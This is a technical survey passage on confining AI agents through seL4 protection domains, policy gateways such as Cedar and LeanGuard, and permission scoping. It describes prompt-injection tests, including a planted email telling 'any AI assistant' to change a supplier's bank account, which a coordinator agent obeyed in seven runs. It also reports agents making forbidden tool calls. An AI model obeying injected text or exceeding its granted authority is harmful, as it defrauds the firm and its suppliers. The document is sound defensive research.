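*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks capabilities and data labels whenever the agent tries to act, so the agent's code doesn't have to pass a special compiler. Actions can also require data of a minimum integrity, and permission to release a secret doesn't override that requirement. In 33 test tasks, the runtime allowed no unauthorised actions and blocked no permitted ones. But a check at run time can stop a program partway, after its earlier steps have taken effect. If a program subtracts £50 from a balance and has a type error in a later step, the TACIT compiler rejects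 the program before it runs, so the balance doesn't change. TACIT programs can still stop partway, because some checks happen at run time, such as whether a file is inside the permitted directory.

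## Agent teams on seL4, a formally verified kernel

TACIT's compiler can't check what an outside program does, so the operating system's kernel has to confine it. The kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a bug in it can undo every restriction that other software places on an agent. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a public list of vulnerabilities shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. The flaw behind the July 2026 escape at OpenAI was also in the software that enforced the limits.

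In November 2026, Alhindi published an experiment in which a team of AI agents pays a small firm's suppliers. The agents run on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines with machine-checked proofs of its main properties.

### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only what has to run with full control of the hardware. Device drivers, networking and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can reach a piece of memory or another program only through a capability it holds. The kernel keeps all capabilities in memory that no program can touch, so no program can forge one.

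The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several properties, not all of which are available on every type of processor:

- Functional correctness: the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes.
- Binary correctness: the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the first proof.
- Integrity: a program can change only the data that its capabilities let it change.
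- Confidentiality: a program can learn only what its capabilities let it read.
- Availability: a program can't interfere with another program's access to resources.

The developers completed the first of these proofs in 2009, after 11 person-years of work, and have found no functional error in the verified code since.

The security properties hold only if the system is configured correctly. If the configuration gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the integrity proof protects neither from the other. The confidentiality proof applies only between groups of programs in separate scheduling domains, so running two agents as separate programs isn't enough.

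The proofs also depend on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as its makers describe, and devices that write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. Heiser adds that the proofs currently apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

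These assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug that let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system through an operation on the processor's cache. Verified versions for 32-bit Arm processors had the bug too, because the proof had assumed that cache operations worked. The next release fixed more faults in code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of them. The proofs still greatly reduce the amount of code that a reviewer has to search for bugs.

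### The accounts-payable team

Alhindi's team has five agents. The coordinator takes the user's request, assigns the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. Only the email agent reads email from suppliers. It passes the invoices to the invoice agent, which compares each one with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them.

Agent frameworks usually run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the authority of all of them. Alhindi puts each agent and each tool in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and its own capabilities. Protection domains cannot reach each other by default. To let an agent use a tool, the designer gives the agent a capability for a channel to that tool, and the kernel checks this capability at every call.

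The email agent's only channel leads to the inbox, so the agent cannot make a payment even if an email causes its model to attempt one. The bank has separate channels for checking its status, adding a payee, approving a payment and making a payment. Of these, the approval agent can use only the channel for approving payments, while the payment agent can use the channels for making payments and checking the bank's status, so every payment needs both agents.

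The bank must also know which agent is calling a tool. seL4 lets the designer attach a number, called a badge, to a capability. The kernel passes the badge to the tool with every call, and the caller cannot change it. The tool then looks up the badge in a table that links each badge to an agent and a function. If a hijacked payment agent writes to the ledger and signs the entry as the approval agent, the ledger still records the payment agent as the author.

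This helps with the recording rule, because the firm can trace each entry to the agent that made it. But a hijacked agent can still write false entries under its own name, or write none at all.

Agents don't hand work to each other through tool calls, because a tool call makes the caller wait and another agent may take minutes. Instead, each pair of agents that may work together shares two areas of memory, one for tasks and one for replies. Each agent can write to one area and only read the other. If an agent tries to write where it may only read, the kernel stops it and the rest of the team keeps running. Every agent also has its own budget of processor time, and a tool's work counts against the budget of the agent that called it, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank with calls can't use up the other agents' processor time.

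The designer lists all the tools, agents and permitted connections in one policy file. A generator and Microkit, seL4's toolkit for systems with a fixed layout, use this file to build the whole system and a report of every capability that each program holds. The layout cannot change after the system starts. Even this small team needs 22 protection domains, 43 channels and 74 areas of shared memory, and the report is 60,207 lines long. That is too long to check reliably by reading, so Alhindi wrote a program to check it.

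### The Rule of Two, applied to a team

The program tests the team against a rule of thumb from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an assistant with all three properties. A spam email could instruct it to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this in any of three ways: let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person approve what it sends. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta recommends supervision by a person or another reliable check.

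The rule applies to one agent at a time, but in a team the three properties can belong to different agents that pass text to each other. Alhindi's program therefore treats the team as a graph. For each agent *a*, it uses the capability report to find F(*a*), the set of functions that *a* can call. The designer has marked the functions with letters: U for those that bring in untrusted input, P for those that reveal private data, and C for those that change something or send something out.

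The program then draws an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can pass text to *y*. This can happen through shared memory, or through a tool that *x* writes to and *y* reads from. R(U) is the set of agents that can call a U function, together with all the agents that anyone can reach from them by following arrows. R(P) is the same for private data. The team breaks the rule if

some agent *a* is in both R(U) and R(P), and F(*a*) contains a C function.

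The program looks for an agent that can act and can receive both an attacker's text and the firm's private data. The table shows the result for the accounts team.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Can change | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier email | None | Nothing | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
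| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping agents | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Approvals, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Payment | None | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |

Each agent passes on its own, but four of the five fail as members of the team. Text from an email reaches the invoice agent directly and the coordinator through the invoice agent. An attack in that text can also reach the approval and payment agents through the ledger, which is the firm's audit trail, because they read the notes that the invoice agent writes there.

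The program finds every path that text could take through these connections, but it doesn't predict whether a model would pass the text on or obey it. A team that fails the check may therefore never suffer an attack. A pass depends on the labels in the policy file, and this team would pass if the designer forgot to label the inbox as untrusted. The arrows are more reliable than the labels because the program takes them from the same description that the kernel enforces, and an agent cannot open a path that isn't in it.

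### Replacing the email agent with a parser

The accounts team needs only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a small program that extracts these four fields and contains no model. Type-directed privilege separation works the same way, except that it uses a quarantined model instead of an ordinary parser. The new team passes the check because no agent reads the rest of a supplier's email.

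To test the graph's predictions on the real teams, Alhindi sent both a malicious email. It came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice for a real order, announced a new bank account, and included a note asking "any AI assistant" to change the supplier's account at the bank before anyone approved the invoice. Each team's inbox also held two ordinary invoices, and the user asked the coordinator to process everything. Each team ran 40 times.

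| Outcome in 40 runs | Original team | Team with the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 | 0 |
| The attacker received a payment | 0 | 0 |

In the original team, the email agent and the invoice agent passed the note along in more than half the runs. The coordinator followed its instructions in seven runs, and in one of those it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test only because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the coordinator changed the account. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

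Splitting payments between two agents doesn't prevent this kind of fraud, because both agents rely on the list of payees. Any payment gate that looks up the payee in the firm's supplier table has the same weakness. The payee rule therefore has to cover changes to the table as well as payments.

The repaired team's zeros come from its structure, much like those in the tests of typed answers, so they would probably hold for a more persuasive email too. They depend on the parser, whose output the check treats as safe. A parser can test an order number against a fixed pattern, but if the supplier field accepted any text, an attacker could put an instruction there and the team would still pass the check. The parser also discards genuine notices of a new bank account along with false ones, so the firm needs another way to handle the genuine ones.

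Other teams need the text itself, for example to summarise a customer's complaint. For these, Alhindi suggests finding the agents exposed to the text and removing their access to private data, removing their ability to act, or cutting them off from the agents that pass the text on. The designer can then rerun the check to see whether the change was enough.

### AgentDojo with fewer functions

Alhindi also tested single agents on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The tests covered 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, each run three times. The simulated bank and chat service stayed outside seL4, but the agent ran in a protection domain and needed a separate channel for each function.

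In one version, the agent had channels for all functions, and in the other it had channels only for the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution uses for the task. Both versions gave the model the full list of functions, so only the capabilities differed.

| Functions the agent could call | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
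| All | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| Only those the task needs | 7% | 43% | 58% |

Running on seL4 gave little protection by itself. With seL4 alone, 48% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52% without it, and Alhindi attributes the difference to chance. The protection came from withholding functions. In the version that withheld them, the kernel refused 2,095 calls that the model attempted under attack.

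Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with all functions available, the kernel stopped 233 in the restricted version by refusing functions they needed. Another 90 failed there without such a refusal, for example because the model ignored the injection that time. So part of the fall from 48% to 7% comes from variation between runs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoided this problem by recording each request from the model once and submitting it under both broad and narrow permissions. Depending on the model, 8.9 to 37.8% of the attacked decisions led to a harmful action under broad permissions, and none did when permissions were limited to the task's own actions and resources.

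The restrictions may also have made Alhindi's agent less useful. It completed 58% of tasks with them, down from 68%. The drop isn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size. The model's list of functions still included the ones it was blocked from calling, so a task could fail because the model tried to call a blocked function it didn't need.

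Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, as a malicious plugin could, so the result didn't depend on whether a model fell for the injection. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's functions available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and 67 succeeded. This result is a better guide for a designer than the 7%, which reflects how often one small model followed one set of injections and then completed the attack. A more capable model might resist more injections, or more reliably complete the attacks when it follows them.

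In both tests, every attack that got past the kernel used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of the model's successful attacks called `send_money`, which the task needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. Rules on each call's arguments, or the labels that FIDES uses, could limit who receives the money. Alhindi proposes putting such checks in a protection domain that no agent can bypass.

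### What the proofs leave out of the prototype

seL4's proofs don't cover the configuration Alhindi tested. The system ran as a debug build on an emulated 64-bit Arm processor, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* excludes debugging interfaces from all the proofs. The system also used a newer version of the kernel, called MCS, which provides the budgets of processor time. The developers have proved functional correctness for that version on RISC-V, another type of processor, but were still working on the proof for 64-bit Arm in July. Heiser expects them to finish verifying it in 2027.

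A verified kernel would be only one part of the trusted computing base. The program that represents the bank must match payments with approvals correctly, the generator must translate the policy file correctly, and the drivers must work. The kernel proofs cover none of this. A bug in the program that represents the bank could let the team pay the same invoice twice, even if the kernel handled every call correctly.

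Another trusted part is the relay, a program outside seL4 that passes messages between the agents and the company that runs the model. The relay holds the key to the model service and handles every conversation. One agent approves payments and another makes them, which protects the firm only if nobody can take over both. The relay can't call the bank itself, but an attacker who controlled it could forge the model's replies to all five agents, and so have one agent approve a payment and the other make it.

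Alhindi didn't measure speed, since timings on an emulator would be a poor guide to real hardware. Speed is probably a smaller obstacle than development effort, though, because an agent spends most of each step waiting for the model. Most agent frameworks don't run on seL4 without changes, so Alhindi wrote the tools as small C programs and the agents' loop in MicroPython, a reduced version of Python. A firm could run an existing framework inside a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and keep each tool in its own protection domain, but the guarantees would be weaker.

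### Permissions for tasks that nobody planned

Alhindi took the exact functions each task needed from AgentDojo's reference solutions. Hagverdiyev also supplied the correct permissions by hand. A firm that runs a general assistant has no reference solution for the next request, and if it grants everything the assistant might need, it recreates the setup in which 48% of attacks succeeded. It could ask the user for permission each time, but users accept nearly all such requests.

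Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a separate model could predict the permissions from a task description. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 labelled tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples in its prompt. The table shows both models' results on 100 new tasks.

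| Model | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

An unnecessary permission gives an attacker more to exploit, while a missing one makes the task fail or forces the agent to ask the user for it. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and that on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary. None of the 12 settings tested met both conditions.

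Prediction still removed much more authority than fixed department limits did. Noyan weighted the 15 permissions by risk and compared both methods with an agent that had all of them. The department limits removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions the model wrongly withheld. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the model grant too much, so the description has to come from the user, not from anything the agent has read.

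*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system in which a model can propose permissions but not grant them. The system divides each permission into fields and assigns each field to one of four sources: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition or the data the agent finds while working. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables, but only the user may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, a fixed program refuses the call because that name isn't in the user's request. Otherwise, the program grants a single-use permission to create one issue.

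Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and the program accepted no unsafe ones. When they treated all four sources as equally trusted, the program accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that distinguishing between the sources matters. But they haven't yet measured how many attacks succeed against a complete working agent, or tried attacks aimed at the step that assigns text to its source.

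This design can cover the recipient of a payment, which Alhindi's capabilities cannot. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) can too, because it checks values such as the recipient and the amount against the user's task. Both work best when the user states those values, but a request to "pay the invoice that came this morning" doesn't specify the payee. *Beyond OAuth* recommends that the agent look up such details before it submits the task, to avoid interrupting the user later. If the agent takes the payee from the invoice at that point, the email determines the payee before any check runs. To obey the payee rule, the agent has to take the payee from the firm's order records.

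Training can make an agent less likely to use authority it doesn't need. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, rewarded a small model for completing tasks and penalised it for exceeding the authority each task required. On 500 tasks not used in training, the share of runs in which the model used excessive authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. That was the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on a smaller test. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not instead of them.

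Setting permissions for each task makes a team harder to check before it starts. seL4 can create and revoke capabilities while it runs, but then no fixed file describes the whole team. A designer could instead fix the largest set of permissions the team may ever have, check that, and then only remove permissions for particular tasks. Removing a function or a connection can't add anything to F(*a*), R(U) or R(P), so if the largest version passes, every smaller one does too. But the largest version will fail for an assistant that may need to read email, search private files and send messages. Under Meta's rule, that assistant needs supervision whenever a task requires all three.

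## Cedar and LeanGuard, which check each tool call against written rules

A policy check can examine a tool call's arguments, which capabilities leave unchecked. If every tool call passes through one gateway, a firm can keep its rules there as short written policies and change them without editing the agent's or the tools' code.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gateway as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS made the policy feature generally available on 3 March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Firms write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions that AWS developed. AWS's descriptions of the gateway cover its features in detail but give no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

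### Permit and forbid rules

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the gateway reaches a decision:

1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the gateway refuses it.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the gateway allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses it.

The last step is called default denial. If a firm forgets to write a rule for a tool, the agent can't use that tool.

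The rules have to fit a schema, which lists the available tools and the name and type of each argument. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway generates the schema from the tools' own declarations. It can then catch some mistakes before a rule takes effect. In an example from AWS's *Policy create and update*, the gateway rejects a rule that names a nonexistent tool.

Suppose the payment agent's bank tool takes a supplier number and an amount in whole pounds. This rule lets the agent pay two listed suppliers less than £5,000 at a time:

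```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<payments gateway>"
)
when {
  ["S12", "S15"].contains(context.input.supplier) &&
  context.input.amount < 5000
};
```

The first part specifies who may act, with which tool and through which gateway. The second part sets conditions on the call's arguments, which Cedar finds in `context.input`. Two requests show the rule at work:

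- The agent calls `pay("S12", 4000)`. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so the permit matches. No forbid rule exists, and the gateway allows the payment.
- The agent calls `pay("S31", 4000)`, because an email told it to. S31 isn't on the list, so no rule matches and the gateway refuses the payment.

Like a typed supplier number, this rule doesn't stop an email from influencing which listed supplier gets paid. A Cedar rule in the gateway also can't enforce the approval rule, because it can use only the call's arguments and information about the user's login, and so can't look up an invoice in the firm's table of approvals. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model can't alter the login information but does supply the arguments, so an `approved` argument wouldn't prove that anyone had approved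 the invoice.

The rule must also contain the list of suppliers. AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum size of 10 KB per rule, enough for roughly a thousand short supplier numbers, and the firm has to edit the rule whenever it adds a supplier. A lookup inside the payment function is therefore still the better check on payees, and the gateway's rule is a second check in case that code has a bug.

The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always block, so the model doesn't waste steps trying to call them. Blocked calls may have wasted steps in this way in Alhindi's AgentDojo test. A firm can test its rules first in a mode that records each decision without enforcing it, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. Meta does much the same with new rules in Policy Zones.

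### Mistakes that automated analysis can find

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between calls. These limits make it less powerful than an ordinary programming language, but they allow a program to translate a set of rules into a logical formula. A solver can then check every possible request instead of a sample. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the versions are equivalent.

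AWS gives examples of four kinds of mistake that this analysis finds:

- **A rule that can never apply.** A refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the writer meant "or".
- **A rule that always applies.** A discount rule accepts any order of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items.
- **Two rules in conflict.** One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids them any refund under $500, so the permit never has any effect.
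- **A change that loosens a policy by accident.** A discount rule excludes limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

A person could easily overlook the last of these. But the analysis can't show whether a rule matches the firm's intention unless somebody has also stated that intention formally. In AWS's own guide, for example, a rule meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less" has the condition `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. None of these checks would flag the rule, because it can apply, doesn't always apply and conflicts with nothing.

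### A proved model and tested production code

The gateway also depends on the program that evaluates the rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote that program twice. AWS wrote a simple model in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the production code in Rust, which has to be fast and give helpful error messages. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, and the Rust code has 15,693, including a parser that the model lacks.

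The team proved in Lean that a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule, that a request with no matching permit rule is always refused, and that rule order makes no difference. They also proved that evaluating a rule never causes a type error if the validator, which checks rules against the schema, has accepted it. While attempting these proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs.

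The proofs apply to the Lean model, but the Rust code handles customers' requests, so the team tests the two versions against each other. A generator creates random rules, data and requests, and both versions evaluate them. If their answers differ, at least one version has a bug. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day and usually covers millions of inputs. The team decided against running the compiled Lean model in production because it would have been hard to debug and few programmers know Lean. They also judged that the tools for verifying the Rust code directly were not ready.

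This method, together with random tests of the Rust code alone, found 21 bugs. In one case, the Rust code accepted IP addresses written with octal numbers, but the model didn't. Sometimes the error was in the model, so the tests also checked the version that the team's proofs were about.

The tests missed some bugs too. The Rust code incorrectly evaluated `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group, and the generator never produced an input that revealed the error. The quality of such tests depends heavily on the inputs. At one point, 35.5% of the generated conditions were simply `true` or `false`, which tests almost none of the evaluator. The team added another generator, for which the figure was 9.7%.

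Building a good generator takes a lot of work. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, report that the Cedar team needed about six months to write a first working draft of about 5,400 lines, and has had to maintain it ever since. Ng and colleagues instead derived a generator automatically from a formal description of valid Cedar rules. They also proved facts about how often it produces useful inputs, which earlier methods of this kind couldn't do. Even so, Cedar's production code is still checked against its model by testing, not by proof as in seL4.

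### Drafting rules from plain language

Few managers can write Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in English. A model translates it into Cedar, the gateway's tools check the result against the schema and look for logical errors, and the model fixes any errors they find. AWS says this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such translations are right, using 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that a fixed program had produced independently. When GPT-6-Luna translated the requirements directly, 132 of its policies (66%) allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. The other 68 were wrong in some way, which is too many for a firm to use such policies without careful review.

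Vatsa and colleagues then tried creating the checks before the policy. A model turns each sentence of the requirements into a small formal condition, which a reviewer approves or rejects. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into two kinds of limit. A floor contains requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling contains all the requests it may allow. The model then writes the policy, and a solver compares it with the limits and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation.

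In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver found a request in which the producer downloaded an embargoed track. That request shows that the policy is too loose and gives the model a case to fix.

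With this method, the same model matched the reference in 178 of 200 cases (89%). Three runs didn't finish. The remaining 19 policies passed all their checks but were wrong because the limits themselves were wrong. In 17 of these, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference refused.

In the album example, if the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The schema also has to record which band each user belongs to. No later check can detect this omission, so the reviewer must notice it. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with human reviewers. They also note that their requirements were more explicit than those in real documents, so a firm should expect more errors than these figures suggest.

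Strict rules are easy to mistake for accurate ones. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for medical agents into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of those rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues also added restrictions from that code. They then applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs of an agent that works with patient records. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

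Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. But a rule that blocked every change would also have scored 259 out of 259, and they didn't measure how many of the blocked changes the policy forbade. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch the protection off if the rules are too restrictive.

### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar gives the same answer to the same request every time. A rule that limits each payment to less than £5,000 therefore allows five payments of £4,000 in a row, or two payments for the same invoice. InfoQ (2026) lists typical rules that Cedar can't express for this reason, such as getting approval before acting, staying under a running total, and not contacting outsiders after reading confidential data.

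AWS has since added rules about past events to its gateway. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that firms write them in Dogwood, a language that also accepts existing Cedar rules. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, HKU SPACE's copy of an AWS post from August, applies Dogwood to an agent that trades shares for a private bank. One rule uses `formerly within 30s` to require that the agent looked up the share's price in the last 30 seconds. Another uses `since` to require that no trade has taken place since the adviser's last approval, so each approval covers only one trade.

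Each session has its own history, and each request carries a session identifier. A request with a new identifier starts with an empty history. The software that assigns identifiers is part of the trusted computing base, because an agent that could choose its own could escape a spending limit by starting a new session. Even when identifiers are assigned correctly, a limit of $60,000 per session doesn't limit what the agent spends in a day.

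The bank example also contains errors that show how hard such rules are to write. The bank wants the agent to lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser. The published rule does the reverse, permitting trading *unless* the adviser has been in contact within the last 15 minutes.

The post also errs by writing most of the bank's requirements as separate permits. Every trade is meant to meet all the requirements, but one matching permit is enough to allow it. The rule on approvals permits any trade under $25,000, so the agent could make such a trade without looking up the price. The bank would need to combine the requirements in a single permit or rewrite each as a forbid rule with an exception.

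### LeanGuard's rules and evaluator

LeanGuard makes this second error harder to commit. It is a policy check for agents that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, published in November. Besides permits and forbids, it has a third kind of rule, the requirement, which must hold whenever it applies. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule causes an error).

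Developers write the rules in Lean, and the agent only makes ordinary tool calls. Before each decision, a program called the adapter fetches the relevant facts from the application's database. For the payment agent, the adapter could fetch the order named in the call, and a rule could require the payee to be that order's supplier. Cedar in AWS's gateway couldn't check this, because it doesn't have access to the order.

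Rules can also refer to a record of earlier events in three ways:

- *Previous*: a condition held at the last relevant event.
- *Once*: an event of a certain kind has happened at some point.
- *Since*: a condition has held continuously ever since a certain event.

For example, the approval rule could require that someone has approved the invoice (*once*) and that the agent hasn't paid it after that approval (*since*). The developer can limit each rule to a period of time, or to events about the same invoice, so that approval of one invoice doesn't count for another.

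An agent could use a single-use approval twice if a tool's reply gets lost. For example, a bank might make a payment but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again. The trading rule in the AWS post checks for a completed trade, so a trade without a reply would apparently leave the approval available for a second one. LeanGuard records the call before it contacts the tool, so the approval stays used up even if the outcome is unknown, and the agent can't pay twice.

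LeanGuard is also fail-closed, meaning it refuses a call if it can't evaluate a relevant rule. For example, a rule might forbid payments to suppliers on a sanctions list. If the list fails to load, LeanGuard treats that as an error and refuses the payment, whereas a poorly written program might treat the supplier as unlisted and allow it.

By contrast, Cedar's evaluator ignores a rule that causes an error, according to Disselkoen and colleagues. Ignoring a permit is harmless because it can't cause more calls to be allowed, but ignoring a forbid can let a forbidden call through. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments in any currency except pounds, and the agent leaves out the currency. If checking the missing currency causes an error, Cedar ignores the rule, and a permit may then allow the payment. Cedar relies on its validator to reject rules that could cause such type errors on requests that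 fit the schema.

LeanGuard's proof covers the program that evaluates the rules. Sankar and colleagues gave each rule a separate mathematical meaning in linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about sequences of events. This logic usually describes the future, so they list the agent's history from newest event to oldest, which turns *once* into "eventually" and *since* into "until". They proved in Lean that the evaluator's answer agrees with the logical meaning for every possible rule and history. Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the policy, so it doesn't slow down individual calls.

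This proof covers the code that makes the decisions, whereas Cedar's proofs cover a model of its code. The guarantee still depends on Lean's compiler and on the unproved programs around the evaluator.

### Forbidden calls in customer service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on the shop, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. They translated the parts of the benchmark's policies that a program can enforce into 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters then each attempted 278 tasks, once without LeanGuard and twice with it. In one guarded version, when LeanGuard refused a call, the agent received only a message that the call had not run. In the other, the agent also received feedback naming the broken rule and giving a hint, such as to ask the customer for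 confirmation.

| | No guard | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a model judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow. The 33 calls, which occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs (about 2%), give a better idea of how much there was to prevent. The count is a minimum because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had given their consent. Seventeen of the 33 calls broke a rule that depends on what happened earlier in the run, for example by changing a customer's phone line before establishing who the customer was. A check that considered each call alone would have missed most of these.

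When the agent received feedback, task completion fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Without feedback, it fell to 68.9%, which is more than chance could produce. Feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, since agents were less likely to repeat a call that had already failed.

The last row of the table comes from a language model that checked each run for breaches of the written policy, including parts that the Lean rules leave out. It made mistakes, partly because it didn't have access to some of the facts that LeanGuard had used. But some of its findings showed real gaps in the Lean rules, which don't cover, for example, an agent that hands a customer over to a human colleague too early.

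Sankar and colleagues also tested whether a program could correct a refused call by itself. The program tries small changes to the arguments and returns a new call only with a proof that the rules allow it. It found a permitted correction for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. So far it has worked only on recordings of finished runs. A permitted call also isn't always the right one. If a supplier's invoice exceeds the limit, the rules would allow a smaller payment, but the firm would still owe the rest.

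### Attacks on a read-only agent

The attack results come from DTap, a set of simulated applications for testing agents. Direct attacks, which put the harmful instruction in the request to the agent, succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and in 5.9% with it. For indirect attacks, which put the instruction in data the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Each effect of a tool call needed a matching permission, such as one to read a certain record or make a certain trade. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's own records and public data, but not write anything. The results for four of the seven areas tested show the effect of this restriction.

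| Area | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, LeanGuard | Direct attacks succeeding, no guard | Direct attacks succeeding, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |

The zeros for travel and finance don't show that LeanGuard can tell legitimate actions from malicious ones, because an agent that can't write anything can't make any trades, including the ones a customer wants. A firm could get the same protection by removing the agent's write tools. Ordinary telecom tasks still worked because they rarely involved writing, so that result shows only that LeanGuard doesn't interfere with reading.

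A fault in the medical tests also affected the overall figures. LeanGuard refused to register patients, so most later steps failed. Outside the medical tests, the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and the success rate for direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. All these rates leave out runs that couldn't be scored, which made up 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones.

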